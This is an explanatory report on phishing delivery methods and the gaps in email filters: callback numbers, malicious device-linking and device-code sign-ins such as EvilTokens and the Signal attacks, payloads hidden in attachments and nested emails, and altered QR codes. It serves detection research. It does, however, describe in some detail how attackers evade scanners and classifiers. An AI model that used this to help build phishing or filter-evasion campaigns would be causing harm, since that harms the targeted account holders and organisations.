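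Emails can request cryptocurrency without a QR code. In Park and colleagues' collection, 10,352 emails asked only for a cryptocurrency payment, and about half of the extortion emails made this request. The 10,352 emails contained 2,539 different wallet addresses. Public transaction records show that 215 of those wallets (8.5%) received at least one payment. Together, they received $414,979, an average of about $1,930 each.

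The team calls this total conservative because payments in Monero, another cryptocurrency, are not publicly visible. But the records don't show why people paid, so some of the money may have come from other schemes that used the same wallets.

### Phone numbers and callback phishing

A callback phishing email gives the recipient a reason to phone the attacker. It often claims that a company has charged them for something they never bought and gives a phone number for cancelling the charge. The person who answers then persuades the caller to reveal sensitive information or install malicious software. The number can appear in the email's text, an image or a PDF, so the victim doesn't need to scan anything.

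A link in an email can also contain a phone number instead of a web address. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) shows that tapping one on a phone opens the dialler with the number filled in. The link has no domain, so the usual advice to check the domain before tapping does not apply. Unit 42 lists phone calls among the functions that a QR code can open, but gives no example of an attack.

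Offline communication was the requested action in 13.6% (394,781) of the emails Park and colleagues studied. This category also includes contact through services such as WhatsApp, so it is somewhat broader than callback phishing. Among emails about invoices, the share was 59%. The team also compared its results with the Nazario corpus, an older collection of phishing emails, and found that offline communication rose from 6.7% of requested actions in invoice emails in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025.

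Many of these invoices are PDFs. Of all the PDFs in the collection, 64.6% impersonated a private company, presented an invoice and asked for offline contact. Emails with PDFs had much shorter messages, so a language model that reads only the email's body would have little to judge. A link extractor might find nothing even if it opened the PDF. To catch the attack, the pipeline would have to read the PDF's text and recognise the phone number as the payload.

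VIPRE Security Group's *Callback phishing jumps 500%, cybercriminals turn trust and legitimacy against organizations* (2026) reports that callback phishing rose from 3% to 18% of phishing incidents in the last quarter of 2025. The 500% in the title is the relative increase. Park and colleagues' figure is fairly close, at 13.6%, but they count distinct emails over thirteen months, while VIPRE counts incidents among its own customers.

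Callback phishing is also only one form of voice phishing. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that voice phishing overtook email phishing as a way into organisations in 2025. Mandiant attributes part of the danger to live conversation, which is harder for automated controls to stop than email. However, voice phishing includes calls that the attacker makes, and these may involve no email. Microsoft, for example, observed nearly ten times as many malicious calls a week on its Teams service at the end of June 2026 as in mid-2025.

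An email filter could check phone numbers against a blocklist, as it does with web addresses, but keeping the list current is difficult. Cisco Talos' *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails* covers 1,652 numbers found between 26 February and 31 March 2026 in scam emails that impersonated PayPal, Geek Squad, McAfee and Norton LifeLock. Only 108 of them, about 6.5%, were active for more than one day, so a blocklist that took a day to update would have been too late for most.

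Talos also gives a median lifespan of about 14 days. This cannot be the median for all 1,652 numbers, and it conflicts with Talos's statement that most lifespans were two to six days. The counts of reused numbers are more reliable.

Six of the ten largest campaigns used internet telephone numbers, which attackers can obtain cheaply and in bulk. Attackers often buy consecutive numbers and move to the next when a carrier blocks one. Numbers from one block, identical except for the last four digits, appeared in fake PayPal emails from 3 to 6 March. Talos therefore recommends grouping emails by the numbers they share and looking for blocks of similar numbers. Blocking a whole range would catch numbers that the attacker has not used yet, but it could affect honest customers with numbers in that range.

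## App links and sign-in codes that hand over an account

An app link, or deep link, opens a particular screen or starts an action in an installed app instead of opening a web page. Messaging apps use these links to add people to groups and to sign users in on a second device. By approving one malicious sign-in link, a victim can give an attacker access to their account without ever seeing a fake page or typing a password.

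### Custom schemes and web links

A link's scheme is the part before the first colon, such as "https" or "mailto". An app can register a custom scheme with the phone, as Telegram does with "tg". The phone then passes every link with that scheme to the app.

Other app links look like ordinary web addresses. The app's maker owns the domain, and the phone's operating system opens certain addresses on it in the app instead of the browser. WhatsApp's device-linking codes can work this way.

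An extractor that looks only for web addresses may discard a link with a custom scheme, which lowers the detector's coverage. It would send a WhatsApp link to the URL classifier, but the classifier would then score an address that really belongs to WhatsApp.

### How a second device gets access

Suppose a woman uses a messaging app on her phone and wants to use it on her laptop too. The laptop requests a new session from the service and displays a QR code that identifies the request. She scans the code with her phone, where she is already signed in, and confirms in the app that she wants to link a new device. The service then connects the laptop to her account. She doesn't need a password because she approved the request from a phone that already has access.

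The approval shows that someone with access to the account agreed, but the code does not identify the owner of the waiting device. If the request came from an attacker's computer, the woman would see the same genuine app and the same kind of approval screen, and approving it would connect the attacker's computer instead of her laptop. A strong password would not protect her, because the attacker does not need to enter it.

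People may also misunderstand what the scan does. When someone scans a QR code in a restaurant, they get a menu, but when they scan a login code, whoever created it gets access to their account. Unit 42 observes that most people don't expect a QR code to trigger so many different functions on a phone.

### How common login codes are

About 3% of the QR codes in Unit 42's data contained app links, and Telegram accounted for 44.7% of those. The next most common custom links were for the Chinese social network RedNote, at 1.8%, and the messaging app Line, at 0.8%. Unit 42 found more than 35,000 QR codes with Telegram links, and 97% of those links were for login. If all these percentages describe the same data, Telegram logins were about 43% of app links and 1.3% of all QR codes.

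Roughly one in five web pages with a Telegram login code was malicious, according to an estimate that Unit 42 calls conservative. The estimate counts pages, and one page can show many codes because each code contains a token for a particular login request. It therefore does not show that a fifth of the codes, or about 7,000, were malicious.

A legitimate Telegram login link and a malicious one differ only in their token, so a classifier given only the link cannot tell them apart. If one in five pages with a login code is malicious, blocking them all would give 100% recall but 20% precision, while allowing them all would give 80% accuracy but catch no attacks.

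The page around the code is better evidence. Unit 42 compares WhatsApp's genuine login page with a phishing page that shows the same kind of code. A logo-matching classifier such as Phishpedia could detect that the second page is not on WhatsApp's site. It would fail if the attacker put the code under an unrelated offer with no logo.

### Attacks on Signal users

The best-documented cases involve Signal, an encrypted messaging app that soldiers, politicians, journalists and activists use. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes how several groups aligned with Russia misused Signal's "linked devices" feature, mainly against Ukrainians. Signal helped Google investigate the attacks.

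Once a victim links the attacker's device, Signal delivers each new message to the victim and the attacker at the same time. The attacker can read the conversations without breaking Signal's encryption or installing anything on the victim's phone.

A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC5792, copied the web page that Signal uses for group invitations. The link on the genuine page opens the group in the app, but the link on the copy began linking the victim's account to a device that UNC5792 controlled. The victim thought they were joining a conversation, so a request from Signal to approve something may not have seemed strange.

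Another group, UNC4221, targeted Ukrainian military personnel. Its phishing sites imitated Kropyva, an app that Ukraine's armed forces use to guide artillery. Visitors saw an invitation to sign in with Signal and then a QR code that linked their account to the group's device. The group also used a script to collect visitors' locations through their browsers.

APT44, a unit of Russian military intelligence also known as Sandworm, used the same feature without deceiving the account's owner. The unit helped Russian troops link Signal accounts on devices captured on the battlefield to its own systems. These attacks involved no phishing email or web page, so an email filter or URL classifier could not have stopped them.

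Black does not say how many people have been victims, and the number would be hard to establish. No central system checks for suspicious newly linked devices, so an attacker may keep access for a long time before anyone notices. The victim can find the extra device in the app's settings, but has little reason to look while the app works normally.

The attacks continued after Google's report. Unit 42 found new malicious domains aimed at Ukrainian Signal users. Clubic's *Le FBI alerte sur un nouvelle campagne de phishing* (2026) reports that the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, renewed their warning in June 2026 and publicly named UNC5792 and UNC4221 for the first time.

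The two agencies also warned about the theft of recovery keys for Signal backups. An attacker can use a stolen key even if the victim creates a new account. Stealing a recovery key is closer to ordinary password theft, because the victim reveals a secret instead of approving a device.

According to Reuter (2026), in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*, attackers in a large phishing campaign had already written to almost 14,000 Signal accounts by January 2026. This figure does not measure how many accounts they took over, and some of those users will have ignored the message.

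Other messaging apps have the same weakness. *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a scam that took over accounts without stealing passwords. Unit 42 also found a code that requested access to a victim's Line account, which would have let the attacker send messages in the victim's name.

### Why scanners see so little

A web crawler is a program that opens addresses and records what happens. If it opens a link meant for Telegram on a server without Telegram installed, the action in the app never takes place. Unit 42 says this is why standard crawlers often can't detect the activity that app links cause. To observe it, an analyst needs a mobile test environment with the right app installed.

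Custom links also have no common format. An analyst who knows which Telegram links request a login still has to work out the format that Line or a banking app uses for the same request. Unit 42 says defenders often have to investigate each case individually. A model trained on one app's links may therefore not work on another's, and an app's maker can change the format at any time.

A suitable test environment can show that a link starts a request to add a device, but legitimate links do that too. To judge the request, the system needs evidence from outside the app, such as the web page that displayed the code or the email that led to the page.

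### Device code phishing

An attacker can obtain a similar approval without an app link or a QR code. Some devices, such as smart TVs and printers, have no convenient way to type a password. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving apps and devices access to accounts, has a sign-in method for these devices called the device code flow.

When someone signs in on a TV this way, the TV requests a short code from the service and displays it. The user opens the service's sign-in page on a phone or computer, enters the code and confirms. The service then issues tokens that give the TV access to the account without the password.

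In device code phishing, the attacker requests a sign-in code and persuades the victim to enter it. Microsoft describes a large 2026 campaign that used emails disguised as invoices, shared files and similar business messages. A link or attachment led to a page with a code and a button to continue to Microsoft. The button opened Microsoft's real device sign-in page, where entering the code authorised the attacker's session.

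Victims who were already signed in only had to enter the code and confirm. Others also had to type their password and complete multi-factor authentication, but they did so on Microsoft's own site and the attacker never saw either. WeLiveSecurity points out that attackers who use this method don't need a convincing copy of a sign-in page.

Passkeys do not prevent device code phishing. They normally protect against phishing because they work only on the genuine site, but in this attack the victim signs in on the genuine site, so the passkey works and the attacker still gets access.

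The codes expire after 15 minutes. In older attacks, the code was already in the email, so the attack failed if the victim read it half an hour later. In the 2026 campaign, the attackers' page requested a new code when the victim arrived, so the time limit no longer protected people who opened the email late.

A URL classifier cannot usefully block Microsoft's sign-in page, but it may catch the page that displays the code. The attackers made this harder by sending victims through compromised legitimate websites and well-known cloud platforms, whose domains have good reputations. A page classifier such as PhishIntention, which checks whether a page asks for credentials, might not recognise a page that shows a code and asks for no password, though some of these pages did ask for an email address.

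Microsoft's email filter therefore looks for these attacks using the sender's behaviour, the message's content and signs that many emails belong to the same campaign, as well as the reputation of links.

### EvilTokens and the growth of device code phishing

Microsoft observed a group it calls Storm-2372 using device code phishing in February 2025, before the 2026 campaign. In a section title of its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) calls the technique "the next generation of credential theft". That phrase is a little misleading, since the attacker obtains tokens and may never learn the password.

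The method spread quickly after criminals began to sell it as a service. One such service, EvilTokens, appeared in February 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month for ready-made emails, phishing pages and AI tools. The tools searched a stolen mailbox for payment discussions, identified employees who could move money, and drafted messages impersonating people the victim trusted. This work had previously taken days or weeks.

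Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the businesses defrauded included real estate firms, banks and healthcare providers. The mailbox figure is useful because it measures successful attacks, whereas most published figures measure attempts that a security product detected.

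Several companies have measured the attempts:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | Device code attacks | Four weeks to late April 2026 | More than 7 million |
| Vekaria and colleagues | Device code phishing campaigns | March to early May 2026 | More than 50,000 |
| ThaiCERT | Growth in device code phishing | 2026, to early April | 37-fold |
| Push Security, cited by Okta | Growth in attacks on Microsoft 365 users | Since the start of the year | 15-fold |

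The figure of 7 million comes from Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026). *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit* (Vekaria, Archa and colleagues, 2026) counts campaigns, each of which can include many emails, so the two totals are not comparable. *Alert* (2026), by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, and Okta, an identity-management company, both report growth as a multiple. A large multiple can describe a small number of attacks if there were very few to begin with.

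Microsoft reported that in the first quarter of 2026, device code phishing had not yet reached the scale of trends such as QR phishing. Barracuda's four-week count doesn't contradict this, because it mostly covers April and the two companies protect different customers.

Dividing 12,000 mailboxes by 7 million attacks also would not give a success rate. The mailboxes were linked to one service over about seven months, while one company detected the attacks, from any service, in four weeks. Microsoft says the campaign it studied succeeded more often than traditional device code attacks, but gives no rate.

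Okta says its researchers and those at the security company Proofpoint saw signs that attackers were moving to device code phishing from an older method, which uses sites that relay a victim's sign-in, like those Tycoon2FA rents out. The two methods can also appear in the same campaign. Microsoft found that most of the phishing pages in a campaign of more than 1.5 million emails on 17 March belonged to Tycoon2FA, but that some activity was linked to EvilTokens.

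In September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 EvilTokens websites and disabled another 150 domains under a court order. British police arrested two men and later released them on bail. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes the service as a leading provider of phishing tools, so its loss could mean considerably fewer attacks.

However, other services could replace it. ThaiCERT had counted at least 11 device code phishing kits by April, including EvilTokens. Cisco Talos has described ARToken, a control panel for criminals that shares infrastructure with EvilTokens and offers many of the same functions. The method still works wherever an organisation allows device code sign-in.

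### Malicious destinations and malicious authorisations

Most phishing detectors look for malicious sites that steal what the victim enters or send the victim something harmful. In device linking and device code phishing, the victim uses a genuine service to approve the attacker's access to an account.

| Attack | Where the victim signs in or approves | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-in page | The attacker's site | Password |
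| Relayed sign-in, as with Tycoon2FA | The attacker's site, which passes the details to the real one | Session token, often the password too |
| Malicious device-linking code | The genuine app | A device linked to the account |
| Device code phishing | The genuine sign-in page | Access tokens |

A detector can identify a malicious destination by checking whether a site belongs to the organisation it appears to represent. A malicious authorisation passes this check because it uses the organisation's genuine page. Whether the authorisation is malicious depends on who started the request, which the page's address and appearance don't show.

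Real attacks often use a malicious destination to lead the victim to a malicious authorisation. UNC5792's fake invitation did this, as did the page that displayed a Microsoft device code. URL and page classifiers can therefore prevent some of these attacks, but only by catching the earlier step. If they miss it, checking the final address more carefully won't help.

The distinction also affects how researchers label their data. A page that offers a prize and shows a Telegram login code might not count as phishing under Chen and colleagues' criteria, since it need not impersonate a brand or ask for credentials. If a researcher labelled it harmless, a classifier trained on that label would learn to let the attack through, and a test with similar labels would count that error as a correct answer.

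The usual advice to check the address before signing in has the same limitation. It is more useful for users to ask themselves whether they were trying to sign in on another device at that moment. If not, they should refuse the sign-in, however genuine the screen looks.

### What the app maker can change

An email filter can block a suspicious message or page, but it can't control what happens in a messaging app or on Microsoft's sign-in page. Only the service that runs the account can change what an approval does, how clearly the service explains it to the user, and whether the service accepts the request.

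Line made the most drastic change by withdrawing the type of link in Unit 42's example, which now produces an error. This stops all attacks through that type of link, but also takes it away from any legitimate users.

Signal has kept device linking and tried to make it safer. It had already added protections against this kind of phishing when Google's report came out in February 2025, but Black doesn't describe them in detail or measure their effect. In May 2026, Reuter reported that Signal would strengthen its phishing warnings to users.

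In August 2026, Signal also began letting users link a second phone. They can choose to transfer their message history and the last 45 days of media, according to *Signal finally makes using multiple Android devices much easier* (Keverenge, 2026). If a victim approved both the attacker's device and a transfer, the attacker would receive old conversations as well as new ones. French authorities advise users to watch this feature closely, as Bada (2026) notes in *Signal permet enfin de lier plusieurs téléphones et tablettes*.

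Warnings alone may not be enough. Microsoft has asked users since 2021 to confirm that they are signing in to the app they expect, but EvilTokens' customers compromised thousands of mailboxes anyway. A victim who believes the email's story may see the question as another step towards opening the document.

Black recommends requiring a fingerprint, a security key or another proof of identity to link a device, if the app offers this. The check could stop someone who has briefly picked up an unlocked phone. It would do less against phishing, because the real owner gives the proof after being misled about its purpose.

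Employers can prevent device code phishing by turning off device code sign-in. Microsoft recommends blocking it wherever possible and allowing it only where necessary, such as for meeting-room equipment. Blocking it protects employees even if the email filter misses a phishing message and they believe it. ThaiCERT gives the same advice and also recommends monitoring sign-in records for suspicious use of device codes.

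Recovery also depends on the service. Greig reports that an attacker could keep access after a password change, because tokens can remain valid without the password. Some attackers also registered a new device within ten minutes of entering an account, which gave them longer-lasting access. Microsoft advises organisations to revoke the account's tokens, but some tokens can keep working for up to an hour afterwards, so it also recommends temporarily disabling the account. For a messaging app, the victim has to open the list of linked devices and remove any they don't recognise.

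The sign-in service can also combine its records with evidence from email. One of Microsoft's alerts fires when a device code sign-in follows a click on a link from an unusual sender. Neither event is conclusive alone, since people routinely click on links from new contacts and sign in on televisions, but the sequence is suspicious. Microsoft can detect the sequence because it runs both the email filter and the sign-in service, whereas a separate filter company would need access to the customer's sign-in records.

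## Web addresses hidden in attachments and altered QR codes

An attacker can also keep an ordinary phishing address and change only its carrier or encoding. A URL classifier could score the address as usual, but only if the extractor can open the file format and searches the file thoroughly enough to find the address.

About 13% of the emails that Park and colleagues studied had at least one image, PDF or calendar file. Images were the most common, in 188,821 emails, followed by PDFs in 138,992. The team did not count Word or HTML attachments, so the share of emails with any attachment may be higher.

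### Reading the message itself

Before a scanner can check an email's attachments, it has to separate the email into its parts, decode them and work out which ones the recipient will see. Emails follow a standard called MIME, which labels each part as plain text, HTML, an image or another type of file. Email programs often encode these parts in Base64, which represents any file as a string of ordinary characters.

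Many emails contain the same message twice, in plain text and in HTML, and email programs usually display the HTML. An attacker can put the phishing message in the version people see and something harmless in the other. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025), a manual analysis of 386 phishing emails, found this in 21% of them. The harmless text included news articles and Wikipedia passages. A scanner that reads only the harmless version finds nothing wrong, and one that combines the two gives its text classifier a phishing message diluted with unrelated text. Park and colleagues avoided the problem by using the HTML version where there was one and removing text that its code hid from the reader.

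In 47% of the 386 emails, the main message was a picture of text, which a scanner can read only with text recognition. Deliberately malformed HTML appeared in 29%. Email programs tolerate these errors and may display the message normally, but a stricter parser may fail to read it. Base64 appeared in 31%, but legitimate emails also use it and it is simple to decode. The percentages overlap because some emails used several techniques, and the sample is too small to show how common each technique is in phishing generally.

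### PDFs and Word files

A PDF is made up of objects such as pages, fonts, pictures and links. It stores a clickable link's address in a separate object, so a scanner can often find the address without displaying the page. The scanner first has to undo the file's compression, which sometimes has several layers. *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026), a dataset for training detectors of malicious attachments, treats nested layers and encoded names as signs that a PDF may be hiding something.

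A QR code in a PDF has no link object for a scanner to read. The scanner can extract each picture and run a QR decoder on it, or draw the whole page as a reader would see it and search the result for codes. Drawing the page takes more computing power but also captures anything the file does not store as a separate picture. Both methods fail if the scanner cannot open a password-protected file.

Recovering the address may still not reveal the phishing page. Unit 42 describes PDFs that imitate signing requests from DocuSign or Adobe and ask the reader to scan a QR code. Many of the codes led through a redirect on a legitimate website, so the decoded address began with a reputable domain. The attackers sent crawlers blocked by a human-verification check to a genuine sign-in page or a Google error page.

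A modern Word file is a ZIP archive that stores its text, link addresses and pictures in separate files. A scanner that searches only the main text can therefore miss the address behind a link. The older DOC format has a different structure and needs its own parser. To find QR codes, the scanner has to extract the pictures or render the pages, as with a PDF.

On 10 February 2026, Microsoft observed a campaign that targeted about 100 organisations with a Word file disguised as a US tax form. Each copy contained the recipient's name and a QR code for a web address that included the recipient's email address. Filters often recognise a known malicious file by its fingerprint, a short value computed from its contents. Every copy of this file had a different fingerprint, so a filter had to open each one and decode its QR code.

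In another campaign that month, several hundred emails carried an Excel file with a button that opened a OneNote file on Microsoft's OneDrive storage service. A link in the OneNote file led to the phishing page. A scanner could easily have found the address in the Excel file, but that address belonged to a legitimate service. To find the phishing address, the scanner would also have had to open the OneNote file.

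A detector can also judge an attachment without finding the web address inside it. *CIC-Trap4Phish* uses static analysis, which examines a file's contents and structure without running it. The ten features selected for PDFs include the file's size and whether it starts with a valid PDF header. For HTML files, the researchers extracted 40 features and kept the 13 most useful. This approach can catch an unusually structured file even when its address stays hidden. However, a phishing PDF made with ordinary office software may have much the same structure as any other document.

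### SVG images and HTML attachments

SVG is an image format that describes shapes in text. An SVG file can also contain links and scripts, and many computers open it in a web browser, which can run the scripts. A scanner that treats the file as an ordinary picture checks only the drawing and misses the script. A scanner that reads the file as text may find a web address, but not if the script assembles the address only when the file opens. In that case, the scanner has to open the file in a sandbox and record which servers the browser contacts.

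Between 23 and 25 February 2026, Microsoft observed more than 1.2 million messages with SVG attachments, sent to over 53,000 organisations. Their subjects included overdue invoices, pension accounts and voice messages. When a recipient opened the file, the browser fetched content from one of three hosts and showed a CAPTCHA, followed by a fake sign-in page. A sandbox could have recorded the contact with the host, but would have had to pass the CAPTCHA to reach the sign-in page.

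An HTML attachment is a web page saved as a file. It opens from the recipient's own device, so it has no web address for a URL classifier to score. Some of these files immediately redirect the browser to a phishing site. Others display a fake sign-in form themselves, so the victim never has to visit one.

A page classifier could score such a form if the pipeline passed it the attachment. But a logo-matching classifier like Phishpedia also needs the page's domain, and a local file has none. The pipeline would need a separate rule for these pages, such as flagging any emailed file that asks for a password.

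A phishing email may itself contain little evidence of the attack. In the 17 March campaign that led to both Tycoon2FA and EvilTokens pages, the messages had a business-like subject, almost no text and an HTML attachment. The attachment sent the browser to a page that screened visitors, then to a page with a CAPTCHA, and finally to a fake sign-in page.

### A message inside a message: the campaign of June 2026

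An email can contain another complete email, usually as an EML file. People use this legitimately, for example to send a suspicious message to their IT department with its technical details intact. The inner email has its own text, links and attachments, and the scanner will miss those links unless it runs its parser again on the inner message. An SPF or DKIM pass for the outer email doesn't show that the inner one is genuine.

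Microsoft found this method in the calendar-invitation campaign of 14 and 15 June 2026, which targeted more than 107,000 users at nearly 19,000 organisations, almost all in the United States. Financial services accounted for 17% of the targets, and technology and retail for 14% each.

The emails posed as a finance and staff update from the recipient's own organisation, whose name appeared in both the sender's display name and the subject. They came from an outside domain with "poker" in its name and passed the DKIM check for that domain. A filter could have detected the mismatch by comparing the organisation in the display name with the sending domain.

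The body contained one line asking the recipient to download a meeting summary, followed by a confidentiality notice. One attachment was a calendar invitation addressed to placeholder administrator accounts at the recipient's domain. The other was an EML file disguised as a recording of a Teams meeting. Its name had an unfilled template field in place of the date, which suggests that the attacker used a tool to generate a version for each recipient.

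The inner email was a fake voicemail notification with a single button, which led to Microsoft's real sign-in service and requested access to an app the attacker had registered there. The sign-in attempt could not succeed, so the service redirected the browser to the destination the attacker had registered for the app. This was a file on the public attachment host of ClickUp, a legitimate work-management service.

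The file was a Windows batch file, a list of commands for the computer to carry out. It downloaded malware to the recipient's computer from a file-sharing site, ran it without showing anything to the user, and then deleted itself. By contrast, 94–96% of the attachment-based attacks Microsoft detected each month that quarter aimed to steal sign-in details.

An extractor that ignored EML files would have missed the button. One that opened them would have found an address on Microsoft's own sign-in domain, which a URL classifier would probably have passed. The system would then have counted the message as covered, although the address it scored contained no evidence of the attack. A page classifier looking for fake sign-in forms would not have helped either, because the link led to a file download. To detect the attack from the link, a scanner had to follow the redirect and examine the downloaded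 file.

Microsoft doesn't explain what the calendar invitation was for, though it may have made the story about a meeting more believable. The figure of 107,000 counts the people targeted, and Microsoft doesn't say how many of them opened the inner email or ran the file.

### How the delivery formats changed

Microsoft publishes the share of QR phishing attacks that use each format. The last two columns below are estimates based on those shares and Microsoft's monthly totals. The Word figures for April are inferred from Microsoft's statement that Word attacks rose by 30% in May.

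| Month in 2026 | PDF share | Word share | PDF attacks (estimate) | Word attacks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 65% | 31% | 4.9 million | 2.4 million |
| March | 70% | 24% | 13.1 million | 4.5 million |
| April | 79% | About 18% | 13.7 million | 3.2 million |
| May | 59% | 38% | 6.4 million | 4.1 million |
| June | 58% | 40% | 4.8 million | 3.3 million |

QR codes placed directly in the email body rose by 336% in March, to 5% of QR attacks, and then fell to almost zero from April to June. Kaspersky also finds malicious QR codes more often in PDFs than in email bodies.

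A scanner that decoded QR codes in PDFs but not in Word files could therefore have covered at most 79% of these attacks in April and 58% in June, with no change to the scanner itself.

Microsoft also reports the formats of all malicious attachments, with or without a QR code. From April to June, HTML files were the most common, at 35–41% each month, followed by PDFs at 24–31%. The share of SVG files fell from 23% in July 2025 to about 7% in the second quarter of 2026. A chart for the first quarter shows SVG at 19%, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the chart has only five categories and leaves out ZIP files.

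Microsoft reports that phishing that hides its pages behind a CAPTCHA recovered in the third quarter, while QR phishing did not. Microsoft also warns about malicious emails that imitated the domains of familiar business services and exposed the risks of security overrides, which are settings that let selected mail through despite the filter's usual rules. With these overrides, a malicious email may arrive even if the scanner can read it.

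### Do attackers rotate formats to evade filters?

Microsoft says the swings between PDF and Word recurred over the past year "as operators appear to rotate between delivery formats". It gives a similar explanation for CAPTCHA-gated phishing in the first quarter, when attackers "appeared to actively experiment" with formats. The totals may also swing because a few large services and campaigns, each with its own preferred format, grow and shrink.

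The change from April to June is weak evidence that attackers rotated file types. The share of QR attacks using Word more than doubled, mainly because PDF attacks fell by about 9 million. The estimated number of Word attacks hardly changed, going from 3.2 million to 3.3 million. In May, Word attacks rose by about 1 million while PDF attacks fell by more than 7 million. Some attackers may have switched to Word, but that would not account for most of the drop in PDF attacks.

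The share of CAPTCHA-gated phishing that used SVG files also rose much faster than the number of such attacks. The share went from 5% in April to 26% in June, but total CAPTCHA-gated phishing fell so far that this works out to an increase from roughly 410,000 SVG attacks to 570,000. Microsoft notes that links in the email body likewise became the most common format in June mostly because every other format had declined.

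The March figures fit rotation better because the volumes themselves moved in opposite directions. CAPTCHA-gated attacks using PDFs more than quadrupled and those using Word files nearly quintupled, while those using SVG files fell by 57%. But the same pattern could also appear if one group became less active and another, which preferred PDFs, became more active. The mix of groups was changing, since Tycoon2FA's share of CAPTCHA-gated phishing sites fell from 76% in December to 41% in March.

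A single large phishing service can change the totals. Tycoon2FA enabled campaigns that sent tens of millions of messages a month to more than 500,000 organisations, according to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026). SVG was one of its preferred formats, and Microsoft links the long decline of SVG to the decline of Tycoon2FA. The service explains the formats of QR phishing less convincingly, since it never accounted for more than a third of QR campaigns in Microsoft's published figures.

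Single campaigns can also affect monthly totals, some more than others. The surge of QR codes in email bodies amounted to about 900,000 attacks in March, fewer than February's SVG campaign sent in three days. One sender could have caused both the surge and the disappearance, although Microsoft doesn't say that one did. Malicious HTML attachments nearly tripled from February to March, but the HTML campaign of 17 March made up only about 7% of the March total and about a ninth of the increase.

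The messages in that campaign probably all came from the same sending tool, but they led to pages run by at least three phishing services. The format may therefore depend on the sending tool as well as on the phishing service.

The totals alone are not enough to establish whether attackers rotate formats. Stronger evidence would be a group that changed format soon after filters began to block its previous one, but Microsoft's reports don't track individual groups. The decline of SVG fits the large-services explanation well. The repeated swings between PDF and Word remain the best evidence for rotation, although the latest swing was mostly a fall in PDFs.

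### QR codes altered to evade decoders

A phone's camera reads whatever appears on the screen, while an email scanner often reads the files that make up the message. Several altered QR codes exploit this difference by looking normal on the screen but not in the files.

Kaspersky (2026) warned on 2 June about QR codes made of text characters, which it called a new tactic, but the idea is older. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks, had already received phishing emails, sent from 22 to 26 December, whose QR codes were drawn with an HTML table instead of an image. It noted that even then the technique was not new. *New tricks with QR codes*, a notice from the German university RPTU, credits Barracuda with an October report on codes made of text characters. Kaspersky points out the irony that phishers once hid links in images to avoid link scanners and now use text to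 avoid image scanners.

Barracuda documented two other alterations in 2025, according to *QR Codes*, a page by the mobile-security company Corrata. Split codes spread the pattern over several images or pages, so no single piece can be decoded. Nested codes are hidden within other visual layers.

Phones can usually read the coloured and stylised codes that many honest businesses use, but these codes cause problems for some detectors, which examine the pattern of modules without decoding it and are designed for plain black and white squares. *ALFA* (2026) first converts the code into a standard grid, and its detector then missed only 0.06% of stylised codes.

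| Alteration | Assumption it breaks | Published response |
|---|---|---|
| Text characters or an HTML table | The code is in an image file | Display emails as plain text (RPTU) |
| Split code | Each image contains a whole code | Check the address on the phone (Corrata) |
| Nested code | The code stands alone in the picture | Check the address on the phone (Corrata) |
| Coloured or stylised code | Modules are plain black and white squares | Convert the code to a standard grid (*ALFA*) |

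The evidence for these responses is uneven. *ALFA* reports a measured error rate, while RPTU offers general advice and Corrata recommends the kind of product it sells. Displaying emails as plain text removes the tables and colours that some altered codes depend on, but it also makes legitimate emails harder to read and does not affect codes in attachments.

A scanner could also render the complete email as the recipient would see it and decode that picture instead of the separate files. This should work for many codes made of text or split between images, because the victim's phone also has to capture the whole code at once. For nested codes, the scanner should keep searching after it decodes one, since a harmless code does not rule out another in the same picture.

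Attackers can also put an unaltered QR code in a less common file type. Corrata describes a campaign in early 2026 that hid encoded phishing addresses in BMP files, an old image format. The emails passed the SPF, DKIM and DMARC authentication checks and reached inboxes. A scanner that decodes only the most common image formats would miss these addresses, just as one that reads PDFs but not Word files would miss addresses in Word files.

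It isn't clear how common altered codes are. The Internet Storm Center describes a string of messages that reached its own inbox, and Kaspersky says it sees codes made of text increasingly often, but neither gives their share of QR phishing. Kaspersky's warning came in the same quarter that Microsoft's count of QR codes in email bodies fell almost to zero. Microsoft doesn't say whether its count includes codes made of text, so the fall may partly reflect attackers switching to codes that its scanner could not detect.

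## Classifiers that judge a QR code without decoding it

A classifier can also estimate how likely a QR code is to be malicious from its pattern of dark and light modules, without decoding the text. If this worked well, it would cover every QR code that the filter could find, whatever the payload, because web addresses, Wi-Fi settings and app links are all encoded as the same kind of grid.

Trad and Chehab made this case in 2025, and three more systems have followed. All four do better than guessing, but they were trained only on QR codes containing web addresses, which are easier to classify when read as text. None of the four studies reports a test on any other kind of payload.

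### Pixels and counted features

Trad and Chehab took 10,000 addresses, half of them phishing, from PhishStorm, a 2014 collection. They turned the addresses into QR codes using the same program and settings throughout. They chose version 13, which has 69 modules on each side and could hold 9,987 of the addresses. Each module became one pixel, so the models received every code as a list of 4,761 numbers.

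The best of six standard models was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. On a test set of about 2,000 codes, a fifth of the total, it reached an AUC of 0.9106, with 83% accuracy and 80% recall. The team then used another model to select the useful pixels and dropped the rest. LightGBM's AUC rose to 0.9133, but with so few test codes, such a small rise could be chance. The paper's abstract gives 0.9106 as the AUC of XGBoost, a similar method, but the results table lists it as 0.9083.

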